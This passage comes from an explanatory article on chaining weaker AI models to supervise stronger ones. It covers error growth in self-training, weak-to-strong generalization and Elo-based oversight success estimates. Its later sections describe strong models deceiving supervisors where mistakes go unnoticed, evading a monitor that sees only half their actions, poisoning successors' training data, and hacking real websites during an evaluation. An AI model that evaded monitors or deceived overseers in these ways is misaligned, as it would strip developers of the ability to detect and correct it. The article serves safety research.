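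Suppose the first labels are all correct, each round adds 1% of new error, and *k* is 1.5. Without a filter, the error is 1% after one round, 13% after five and 75% after nine. With a filter that removes 60% of the wrong labels each round, the error never exceeds 2.5%.

The error levels off if *k* × (1 − *f*) is below 1 and keeps growing if that product is 1 or more. The table uses a constant *k* of 1.5 and a constant new error of 1%.

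| Wrong labels removed | *k* × (1 − *f*) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | Passes 70% in round 9 |
| 30% | 1.05 | Passes 70% in round 31 |
| 35% | 0.975 | Settles at 40% |
| 40% | 0.9 | Settles at 10% |
| 60% | 0.6 | Settles at 2.5% |
| 90% | 0.15 | Settles at 1.2% |

A small change in the filter can therefore make a large difference. If harder problems reduce the share of wrong labels the filter catches from 60% to 30%, a stable process becomes unstable.

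The formula works best for small error rates, because removing labels also shrinks the training set. If half of 100 labels are wrong and the filter removes 30 of those 50, then 20 of the remaining 70 labels are wrong, or 29%, instead of the 20% the formula gives. In practice, *k* can also change from round to round.

If *k* is below 1, the student corrects some of its teacher's mistakes, and the error levels off even without a filter. Theories of weak-to-strong generalization describe when this can happen. Research on self-training with gradually changing data gives limits on how fast errors can grow when the student doesn't correct them.

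### How a student can drop its teacher's mistakes

A student can improve on its teacher if it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, according to one explanation that Lang and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Oh, Song and Yun (2025) summarise in *From Linear to Nonlinear*.

Suppose a student tends to give similar film reviews the same label. If the teacher mislabels one of five similar reviews, the student will usually follow the other four labels. If the teacher makes random mistakes on 10% of reviews, fewer than 1% of such groups of five will have mostly wrong labels. But if the teacher misreads every review that contains the words "not bad", its mistakes are consistent, and the student can learn them.

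Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They show that a student beats its teacher if its predictions are close enough to the average prediction of the teachers that could have produced it. Suppose the true value is 10, and four equally likely teachers would predict 8, 10, 12 and 14. Their average squared error is 6. A student that predicts their average, 11, has a squared error of 1. The student removes the variation among the teachers but is still 1 too high, because the teachers are 1 too high on average.

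A student normally learns from only one of these teachers, so it isn't obvious how the student could find the average. Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough student does so in one type of regression, which may help explain why larger students often do better.

Limited data can also stop a student from copying its teacher exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows this for linear regression, with a teacher and student of the same size and no early stopping. The student has more parameters than examples, and training gives it the smallest weights that match its teacher's labels. A hundred examples reveal the teacher's weights in only a hundred directions, so the student cannot copy the rest.

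A student that learns only the main directions of its teacher can have a smaller error than the teacher if the directions it misses contain more noise than useful information. Suppose the teacher's squared error is 5, with 1 from noise in the main directions and 4 from noise in the minor ones. A student that learns only the main directions has an error of 1 from noise, and missing the useful signal in the minor directions might add another 1, for a total of 2. With too few examples, the student would miss the main signal as well, and with too many it would copy all of the noise. The number of examples that helps depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, and it can fall into two separate ranges. In some cases where the student has more features than its teacher, additional labels only help.

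Oh and colleagues describe a way a student can learn something its teacher cannot. In their mathematical model, an example contains an easy clue, a hard clue or both, along with noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy clue and the tail the hard one. The teacher is a linear model that cannot use the hard clue, so it guesses when an example contains only that clue. When both are present, the teacher gets the label right from the easy clue, and the student can use these examples to learn the hard clue.

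In their simulation, 30% of examples had only the hard clue, and the teacher was 85% accurate. A student trained on 20,000 of the teacher's labels became almost perfectly accurate early in training. The researchers prove that a student in this setting can, at some point in training, predict the true label for every training example, including those the teacher got wrong.

Further training then undid the correction, and accuracy fell. Oh and colleagues observed this drop but did not prove that it must occur. They suggest that once the student gets the correctly labelled examples right, those examples have little further effect on it, so the wrong labels dominate the later updates.

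Early stopping was not always necessary. With 2,000 examples, the student finished training with higher accuracy than its teacher. With 75, it fitted the teacher's labels perfectly but did no better than the teacher.

Oh and colleagues also used pairs of handwritten digits to test the effect of data size. The task was to tell whether both digits were even or both odd. They made the digits 4 to 9 very faint, to act as hard clues, and surrounded each digit with noise. They averaged the results over five runs.

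| Teacher-labelled examples | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory suggests. This is weak support for the theory, because the gain is never more than 2.4 points and the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs.

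### Whether correction continues at later steps

These explanations cover only a single step from teacher to student. Their conditions may not hold at the next step, because the mistakes that remain after one step tend to be those the student could not correct.

In the film review example, the first student's remaining mistakes apply to whole groups of similar reviews. Those labels contain no contradictions, so a second student of the same kind would copy the mistakes. In the number example, every new teacher predicts 11, so averaging has no variation left to remove. The student that learned only the main directions has already lost the noise in the minor ones, so another round with the same amount of data doesn't help further.

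A larger student could still make progress if it distinguishes cases that the smaller one did not. For example, it might represent "not bad" and "bad" differently, so the old labels would no longer fit a consistent pattern. This is a reason to use larger models along a chain instead of repeating the training with one model.

New problems can also keep the process going. The mechanism Oh and colleagues describe could work again if the next problems combine clues the current model can already use with slightly harder ones. Lee and colleagues think something similar happens when difficulty rises gradually. A 17-digit sum, for example, uses mostly the same steps as a 16-digit one.

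Early stopping is harder to rely on in a chain. A developer would have to find a good stopping point at every step without correct answers to check against, and a student that trains for too long passes its teacher's mistakes on to the next model.

Training a model on its own labels is the least promising case, because a model can easily fit its own mistakes. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested this on eight datasets, including mathematics, planning and science questions. Models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters each labelled data for the next larger model, up to 7 billion. The students got more answers right than their teachers. The researchers then had each student relabel the same data and trained a second version of the student on the new labels. The second version got fewer answers right than the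 first.

This result is worse than that of EleutherAI's similar experiment, where repetition brought no consistent gain. It occurred even though the new labels were more accurate than the original teacher's.

The drop in performance is better established than its cause. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence and a lack of variety in the student's labels. They argue that these labels mostly reinforce the model's existing predictions, whereas a weaker teacher's labels differ more from those predictions. As evidence of overconfidence, they point out that the students got some examples wrong that their teachers had labelled correctly. But any imperfect student would make some errors like these, and counting right and wrong answers doesn't measure confidence.

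Mixing the student's labels with the teacher's worked better than using the student's labels alone, but using only the teacher's labels worked better still. The students did best when they trained only on the teacher's correct labels, so the benefit of weak labels did not come from the errors in them.

Some differences between teacher and student have to come from the training itself. Kumar and colleagues found that hard labels worked better than soft ones. On the school photographs described earlier, accuracy was 83% with hard labels and 80% with soft ones. In a test with gradually rotated handwritten digits, the gap was much larger, at 84% to 44%. The old model already matches its own soft labels perfectly, so training on them does not require the new model to differ. Hard labels push the model to become more certain, which helps when most labels are right but could worsen the overconfidence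 that Zhou and colleagues suspect.

### How fast errors can grow when the data change

Kumar and colleagues also derive a limit on how much damage self-training can do. They consider a linear classifier that adapts to a series of datasets, each slightly different from the last. The classifier gives every example a score, and the sign of the score determines which of two labels the example gets.

The loss depends on how close the classifier came to a mistake. An example has a loss of 1 if its score is on the wrong side of zero and a loss of 0 if it is on the right side by at least 1. In between, the loss falls evenly from 1 to 0. Let *L* be the average loss on the old data, and let *s*, which is below 1, be the most that the shift to the new data can change any example's score.

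The argument then has three steps.

1. **Label the new data.** The old classifier can mislabel an example only if the example's old score was on the wrong side or within *s* of zero. Each such example had a loss of at least 1 − *s*. Their share of the data is therefore at most *L* / (1 − *s*), which also limits the share of wrong pseudo-labels.
2. **Train on the pseudo-labels.** Suppose the best possible classifier for the new data has a loss of *L*\* with correct labels. The wrong pseudo-labels can raise its measured loss by at most *L* / (1 − *s*). The new classifier minimises the measured loss, so it does at least as well by that measure.
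3. **Return to the correct labels.** Switching back to the correct labels can add the same amount again, because the two sets of labels differ on at most that share of examples.

Ignoring the extra error from having limited data, this gives

new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − *s*) × *L* + *L*\*

In the opening formula, the amplification factor can be as high as 2 / (1 − *s*), which is always at least 2. Even if the factor is exactly 2 and a perfect classifier exists for every dataset, the upper limit on a loss that starts at 1% rises to 64% after six steps and 128% after seven. The limit is then useless, since the loss cannot exceed 100%. If *s* is 0.5, the factor is 4 and the limit passes 100% after four steps.

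If the initial loss is zero, a perfect classifier exists at every stage, and data are unlimited, the gradual approach keeps the loss at zero however far the data eventually move. Each round trains the classifier to leave a safe distance between its boundary and the new examples, which protects it during the next shift. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a classifier that starts with no errors but skips the intermediate data gets every label wrong after two shifts.

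Errors can grow exponentially, as a variation on another of their examples shows. All the points lie on a line, and the classifier labels those above 0 as positive. Half of the points are negative and stay at −10. Most of the positive points are at 1, but some, making up 1% of all points, are at −0.45, where the classifier wrongly labels them negative.

In the next dataset, a further 0.5% of the examples move from 1 to 0.5. The classifier still labels them correctly, and the wrongly labelled examples at −0.45 keep the boundary where it is. In the dataset after that, the group at 0.5 moves to −0.45, where the classifier mislabels it, and the error rises to 1.5%. If a group half as large as the current error moves the same way every two steps, the error reaches 17% after 14 steps. A boundary at −5 would have labelled every example correctly throughout.

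In the original version, the error doubles about every two steps. But with the paper's positions and group sizes, moving the boundary to −0.5 would fit the pseudo-labels better and correct the mistakes. The smaller groups and different positions used here avoid this problem. The example supports the claim that the error can grow exponentially, but not that it can double at every step.

Exponential growth is a worst case. Kumar and colleagues show that if the data don't change between rounds, the loss grows at most linearly, by no more than its initial value each round. They also show that when each class forms a simple bell-shaped cloud, unlimited data and a good enough starting classifier let self-training find the best classifier at every step, so errors don't build up.

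### A limit that grows more slowly

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the multiplication with addition. They start from the fact that if a classifier's output changes smoothly, its average loss cannot change much between two similar datasets. Each step then adds an amount that depends on the size of the shift and the number of examples. Their result has the form

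final error ≤ initial error + O(*T*Δ + *T*/√*n*) + Õ(1/√(*nT*))

Here *T* is the number of steps, Δ is the average shift per step, and *n* is the number of unlabelled examples at each step. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. The product *T*Δ is the total distance the data shift, so a more direct path is better. The term *T*/√*n* is the error from learning from limited data at every step, and the last term shrinks as the total amount of data grows.

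For example, if each step adds at most 2 percentage points of error, an initial error of 1% could grow to at most 15% after seven steps. The earlier limit would have passed 100% by then.

Wang and colleagues also calculate the best number of steps:

best *T* = max{ *D* / Δ, Õ((1 / (1 + Δ√*n*))^(2/3)) }

*D* is the direct distance between the first and last datasets, and Δ is now the largest average shift that the developer allows. The first expression is the smallest number of steps that can cover the distance. Without the factors hidden by Õ, the second is always below 1, and is about 0.3 with a shift of 0.1 and 2,000 examples per step. Any advantage from adding more steps than necessary therefore depends on the hidden factors, and a developer cannot get an actual number from the formula.

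In their experiments on four datasets, including the school photographs and rotating digits, the final error first fell and then rose as they added steps. Finding the best number of steps for each dataset required correct labels for the data at the final step.

The improved limit also doesn't explain why gradual training helps, because the same fact about similar datasets applies to the original classifier with no further training. That classifier's error can rise by at most a constant times the direct distance to the final dataset, which is never longer than the path through the intermediate ones. Its guarantee is therefore at least as good as the one for gradual training, and it avoids the error added by learning from limited data at each step. Kumar and colleagues' limit grows much faster when there are errors, but it can guarantee success over distances where the original classifier would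 fail.

### Applying these limits to harder problems

Both results concern data that change gradually, such as photographs from successive decades. Neither gives a number that a developer could use for a series of increasingly hard problems, and some of their assumptions fit that case better than others.

The model must already solve most problems at the next level, which is true of backwards addition but not of every task. Each new problem should also be close to an old one, but it isn't clear how to measure the distance between a 16-digit and a 17-digit sum. A transformer might process them in similar ways, but the theories define distance between inputs of a fixed size. The closest equivalent to the safe distance in Kumar and colleagues' theory may be a model's ability to solve problems somewhat beyond its current level, as the models for backwards addition did.

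Slowly raising the share of hard problems is not enough if those problems are much harder than the easy ones. Kumar and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, starting with nearly upright ones and ending with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradually increasing the rotation gave 88% accuracy on the final digits. Using only the two extremes and slowly increasing the share of rotated digits gave 33.5%, about the same as the 33% from going straight to the final set. A developer who slowly adds very hard problems to a set of easy ones may likewise get little benefit, because the hard problems are still just as far beyond the model.

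The theories also leave out some things that can help. In the addition loop, the model keeps training on correct answers to easier problems, whereas the classifier in Kumar and colleagues' procedure trains only on pseudo-labels after the first stage. But both theories also simplify the task by using only two labels. A sum has many digits that the model can get wrong, and every new length requires answers the model has never given before.

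### The error avalanche in addition

In Lee and colleagues' experiments without a filter, ordinary addition ended in an error avalanche, in which wrong labels led to more wrong labels, but backwards addition went 84 rounds without one. If each wrong label had led to 1.5 new mistakes, even one new error per million labels in each round would have pushed the error rate past 70% by round 32. So either new errors were extremely rare, or the model corrected most of its wrong labels. Correction can probably continue for many rounds when one simple rule solves every problem.

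The researchers tested how much error the model could tolerate by adding mistakes on purpose. They first looked at the mistakes it made naturally in backwards addition. Wrong digits were usually off by one, and missing digits were mostly near the end of the answer. They then created four kinds of false answers, shown here for the correct answer 232451.

| Kind of error | Example of a false answer |
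|---|---|
| A random number of the same length | 718306 |
| Some of the last three digits changed by 1 | 232542 |
| One to three of the last three digits removed | 23245 |
| Digits changed and removed | 23254 |

They added these errors after round 5 or round 20, ran five more rounds, and measured the accuracy. The model tolerated errors up to a certain share, but above that its accuracy collapsed. Changed and missing digits did more damage than random numbers. The model tolerated more errors after round 20 than after round 5.

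Random numbers are probably less harmful than answers that lose digits near the end because they contain no rule to learn. The shortened answers all push the model towards stopping too early, which also affects longer sums. Wilson and colleagues found a similar difference in reinforcement learning, where random reward errors did no harm but errors related to length did. A filter therefore needs to remove consistent mistakes above all, even if it lets more random ones through.

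The greater tolerance in later rounds is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. By then the model had completed more training, was working on longer sums, and had more earlier answers to learn from.

The existence of a tipping point also shows what is missing from the opening formula. With a constant *k*, the process either absorbs every one-off shock or amplifies every one. In the experiment, the model absorbed small shocks and amplified large ones, so *k* must increase with the error. Suppose, as another illustration, that

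next error = 10 × (current error)² + 1%

The error then settles at about 1.1% if it starts below 8.9%, and keeps growing if it starts above that. From 8%, it falls to 7.4% and then 6.5%, while from 10% it rises to 11%, 13%, 18% and 34%. A process like this could look safe for many rounds and then collapse after one unusually bad batch or one overly large jump in difficulty.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the model eventually corrected the wrong answers it had trained on. They selected the sums it had got wrong in its self-labelled 19-digit data and retested it on them in later rounds. Its accuracy on these sums fell, so repeatedly training on the mistakes reinforced them.

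Even so, the model could go on to solve longer sums. It seems to have memorised the wrong answers as exceptions and used the correct rule elsewhere. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, the student that beat its teacher with 2,000 examples had also fitted the teacher's mistakes. Lee and colleagues conclude that memorised mistakes do little harm as long as they don't dominate the training data.

Mistakes in labels from earlier rounds are harder to correct if the model checking the labels has trained on them. Even a more capable model may repeat those mistakes, so a separate model that has never seen the labels would be a better judge. The same problem affects testing, because a model that agrees with its old labels may only have memorized them.

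### Model collapse and keeping old data

Model collapse is a related problem in which models lose quality as they train repeatedly on their own output. Much of the research on it concerns models that generate text or images rather than solve set problems. Lee and colleagues' review of this research cites two papers by Shumailov and colleagues, from 2023 and 2024, which found that repeated training on unfiltered output made models forget the original data and made rare kinds of content even rarer.

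Other researchers questioned whether this decline is inevitable. Lee and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) among those who found that the risk is lower when the original data stay in the training set than when generated data replace them.

Suppose a model estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 measurements, then generates 1,000 new measurements for the next model. The first model's only error is random error from its limited sample. The table shows the expected squared random error of later models, as a multiple of the first model's, and what happens if each model generates heights that are too large by a fixed amount, *d*.

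| Training data for each new model | Random error, 10th model | Random error, 100th model | Bias, 10th model | Bias, 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest generated data only | 10 | 100 | 9*d* | 99*d* |
| All original and generated data so far | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9*d* | 4.2*d* |
| Half original data, half newest generated data | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0*d* | 1.0*d* |

If generated data replace the old data each round, both random error and bias keep growing. Adding the new data to the old nearly stops the growth of random error, but bias still grows slowly because the original measurements make up a shrinking share of the total. Keeping that share at one half stops the growth of both.

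The addition loop falls between the last two rows, since it keeps all earlier data but uses the newest set for half of the training. The seed answers remain correct but cover only the shorter sums. They can still help with longer sums because the same rule applies to both.

This protection is weaker when harder problems require different methods. Correct answers to school algebra can stop a model from forgetting algebra, but they cannot fix a mistaken method in calculus. Keeping all the earlier pseudo-labels may even reinforce that method, since the model can memorise its mistakes. A developer would probably need some correct answers at each new level, and would have to keep their share of the training steady as the generated data accumulate.

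## Series of overseers when the next model may not cooperate

The models' mistakes described so far came from a lack of ability. A model labelled a long sum wrongly, for example, because it could not reliably add numbers of that length. A capable student might also behave as intended on material its supervisor understands and misbehave elsewhere. The supervisor would then see very few mistakes. Training the student further on the supervisor's labels would not help much, because the labels are least reliable where the student misbehaves.

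### Where a student's mistakes fall

Yang, Shen and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Super(ficial)-alignment* in 2024. Their main models, several versions of GPT-2 and OPT along with Mistral-7B, are now old and small. The models had to pick the more harmless of two replies to a user. A weak model learned from 4,000 correctly labelled pairs, then labelled another 4,000 for a stronger model.

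The researchers trained one copy of the stronger model on those labels alone and another with a second, conflicting goal. In the more realistic version of the test, the second goal came from 4,000 pairs of replies labelled for helpfulness. The goals conflicted because the more helpful reply is sometimes the more harmful one.

The second goal makes the model lose some answers it would otherwise have got right. The deception score is the share of these losses that the weak model was badly placed to notice:

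deception score = (losses on pairs that the strong model knows and the weak model does not) / (all losses)

A model "knows" a pair if, after training on correct labels, it is at least 75% confident in the right reply. If the strong model loses 200 correct answers because of the second goal, and 80 of those are on pairs that only the strong model knows, the score is 80/200, or 0.4.

When the models learned to score replies, almost all the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. The scores rose as the gap in ability between the weak supervisor and the strong model grew, so Yang and colleagues tried putting an intermediate model between each weak supervisor and Mistral-7B. This raised Mistral's accuracy and consistently lowered its deception score, but did not eliminate deception. They suggest that the intermediate model can judge some pairs that the weak one cannot,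 which leaves fewer pairs on which mistakes can go unnoticed.

The score shows where the losses fall, but not why. A weak model's labels give the least support to the right answer on pairs it does not know, so a competing goal could change the strong model's answers there first, even if the strong model had not noticed its supervisor's limits. Yang and colleagues think stronger models are more prone to deceive, because the score grew faster than the share of pairs that only the strong model knew.

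They also found that training only on the weak model's correct, confident labels did not lower the score. This makes wrong labels a less likely cause, but these labels include few examples of what the weak model does not know, so the strong model would still get little guidance on those cases.

The score can fall even when the number of hidden mistakes does not. If losses stay at 80 while the total rises from 200 to 250, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.32. The higher accuracy makes this a less likely explanation for the intermediate model's benefit, but each result comes from a single run. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception between negotiating language models, still treats it as an open question whether stronger models actively exploit their supervisors' limits.

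### Rating the overseer and its opponent

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a whole series of overseers is to succeed. It treats each step as a game between a trusted overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. If the overseer wins, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The paper calls this process nested scalable oversight.

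The calculation uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn the results of games into a number for each player. An overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

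Each language model has a general ability rating and two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a game rises in a straight line with its general rating, between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a model is too weak to play the game properly, and on the upper plateau, more ability no longer helps. The slope is the number of points a model's game rating rises for each point of its general rating.

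Two gaps describe the problem as a whole. The general gap is the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the final model. The domain gap is the final model's rating as an opponent minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. If both slopes are 1 and the series has *n* equal steps, the overseer's lead at every step is

lead = general gap − domain gap − (general gap / *n*)

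The first two terms give the overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. The last term is the amount by which each opponent is stronger than its overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the total chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

total success = [1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))]^*n*

### When more steps help

The table applies the formula to two cases. At equal ability, the overseer has an advantage of 200 points in the first case and 1,000 points in the second.

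| General gap | Domain gap | Steps | Overseer's lead | Success at each step | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 1 | −300 | 15% | 15% |
| 500 | 300 | 2 | −50 | 43% | 18% |
| 500 | 300 | 3 | 33 | 55% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 500 | 95% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6 | 833 | 99.2% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 950 | 99.6% | 92% |

In the first case, adding a second step slightly raises the overall chance of success, but adding a third lowers it. Each overseer in the three-step series has a 55% chance of winning, so the chance that all three win is only 16%. In the second case, shorter steps make each overseer so reliable that the overall chance keeps rising up to six steps.

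Extra steps help only if the overseer has the advantage over a model of equal ability. Without that advantage, its chance of success is at most 50% however small the step, and each added step is another chance to fail. With both the general and domain gaps at 400, for example, the overall success rate falls from 9% with one step to 6% with two. A small advantage may not be enough. With a general gap of 100 and a domain gap of 50, the rate falls from 43% with one step to 25% with two.

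When the overseer's advantage is very large, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps approaches the general gap times 0.00576, or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,000, this gives 5.8 steps, which is consistent with the six in the table.

If the two slopes differ, the overseer's advantage changes along the series. In the team's numerical tests, extra steps stopped helping at about the point where the average advantage over the whole range reached zero.

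The case with the larger general gap has the better odds because the two cases describe different games. The second game favours overseers so strongly that an opponent 1,000 general points above the first overseer is only its equal. Within a single game, a larger gap usually makes oversight harder.

### Estimates from four games

To find realistic slopes, the team had up to 14 language models play four games against one another in early 2025. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o. The table gives the estimated success of a whole series when the final model is 400 general points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

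| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

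In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, models gained more as overseers than as opponents when their general ability rose, so the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, they gained more as opponents, so overseers lose their advantage as the models get stronger, and two steps are best only over a middle range of gaps. The stronger models more often produced a modified program that worked as intended. When they did, overseers caught the fault about as often as with weaker models, so the stronger models were not better at hiding faults.

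The 14 models tested covered a range of only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so these estimates for a gap of 400 extend the fitted lines past the data. The estimates also assume that no model reaches a plateau.

Engels and colleagues point out other limits. They played only single steps and calculated the results of longer series by multiplication, which assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, errors at one step could make later errors more or less likely. The opponents also misbehaved because their prompts told them to. Training models to misbehave would be a more realistic test, but the team could not retrain many of the models because they were proprietary.

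An overseer's win in a game may also be a poor reason to trust the model it beat. Spotting a hidden fault prevents some harm, but it does not make the model that put it there any more trustworthy. Someone would still have to correct that model before it could oversee the next one, and the games do not test whether such correction works.

Even a reliable series becomes risky if a developer has to repeat it. If each run has a 95% chance of success, the chance that every run succeeds falls to about half after 14 runs. Engels and colleagues give a general version of this calculation, in which one failure means a permanent loss of control.

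### Inherited faults and second looks

If the first overseer consistently misses one kind of bad behaviour, a student trained on its labels may learn to miss it too, and so may every later model. Honest errors are passed on in the same way, and consistent ones are the hardest to remove.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. In the six-step case, each overseer succeeds 99.2% of the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first overseer has a blind spot that all the later ones inherit, and that each step then succeeds only half the time. The total chance of success is

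0.9 × 95.2% + 0.1 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 86%

Even if every overseer without the blind spot were perfect, this would rise to only about 90%. The developer would gain more by finding the blind spot, perhaps with an overseer trained on different data. A model from another company might help, though models from different companies also share many errors.

When faults are inherited, the simple product can be either too low or too high. In this example, average success at a single step is 94.3%, including the cases with the blind spot. Multiplying that over six steps gives 70%, lower than the true 86%. The product is too high if a researcher tests only sound overseers and assumes the real ones are sound too.

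Multiplying the success rates of the steps also assumes that every failure is final, although a developer may be able to go back and check earlier models again. In the two-step version of the first case, each step succeeds 43% of the time. If a later check caught half of the failures before they did harm, and the developer could repair them, each step would succeed 71% of the time, and the chance that both succeed would rise from 18% to 51%.

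A second check is only useful if it does not depend on the model under suspicion. A model that has evaded its overseer's checks could also mislead the developer about its own past or about the models it has approved. Either people or an earlier trusted model with more time and better tools could do the second check.

### How Anthropic uses current models on their successors

In 2026, Anthropic described several ways in which its Claude models help to train, test and monitor one another. Its February 2026 Risk Report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, gives a clear example. Anthropic gave the previous model, Opus 4.5, the company's full training code and asked it to examine each reinforcement learning environment, a set of tasks and rewards used to train models. Opus 4.5 scored each environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or similarly broad goals. The grading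 failed to run for a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18.

Models also do much of the testing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main test of this kind, describes 2,300 sessions for each new model. In each session, an investigator model puts the new model into a simulated situation, and a separate judge model scores its behaviour on about 30 aspects, including safety and honesty. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic called the model its most aligned so far on this audit.

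At Anthropic, less capable models monitor more capable ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a blog post about the company's later report, lists Opus 4.8 as a monitor of internal traffic. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 states that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable model. Monitors check roughly half of the text from internal agents at some point. A second stage removes false alarms, and researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring does not cover all use by agents and is easy to disable.

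A monitor that checks only half of a model's actions could still catch repeated misbehaviour. If that half were chosen at random and the monitor recognised every violation it saw, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of five violations. But if the model could tell which half the monitor saw, it could misbehave only in the other half and avoid being caught, and this selective good behaviour is what makes a series of overseers so hard to rely on.

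These arrangements resemble nested oversight because Anthropic uses models it knows fairly well to check models it knows less well. The case for trusting Opus 4.6 also relies on its being a small step from Opus 4.5. Anthropic argues that the two models are similar in training and ability, and that wide use of Opus 4.5 produced no significant signs of coherent misaligned goals. The company cautions that this argument would not work for every future model, because it requires a similar predecessor that is not dramatically less capable.

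However, Anthropic based that trust in Opus 4.6 partly on human experience with earlier models, outside testing, trial use and some study of the models' internal workings, and not on an examination set by Opus 4.5. A closer match to the theory would require measuring how often each overseer succeeds against opponents that are trying to get past it. Scores from an ordinary audit cannot replace those measurements, since the new model may have behaved well throughout the audit.

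The overseers are also less independent than the theory assumes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that most of the evaluators come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, raised a similar concern about how much of that model's evaluation relied on Claude models, including Opus 4.6 itself. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it.

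A fault could also pass to later models through training data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic heavily uses two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, for coding and generating data. If that data helps to train a successor, the successor could learn a fault that no overseer has noticed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the eight threats considered in Anthropic's August report, including a current model poisoning the training data of future models or leaving hidden faults in code to help them.

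Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice such problems in time. He points out that some of its models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.
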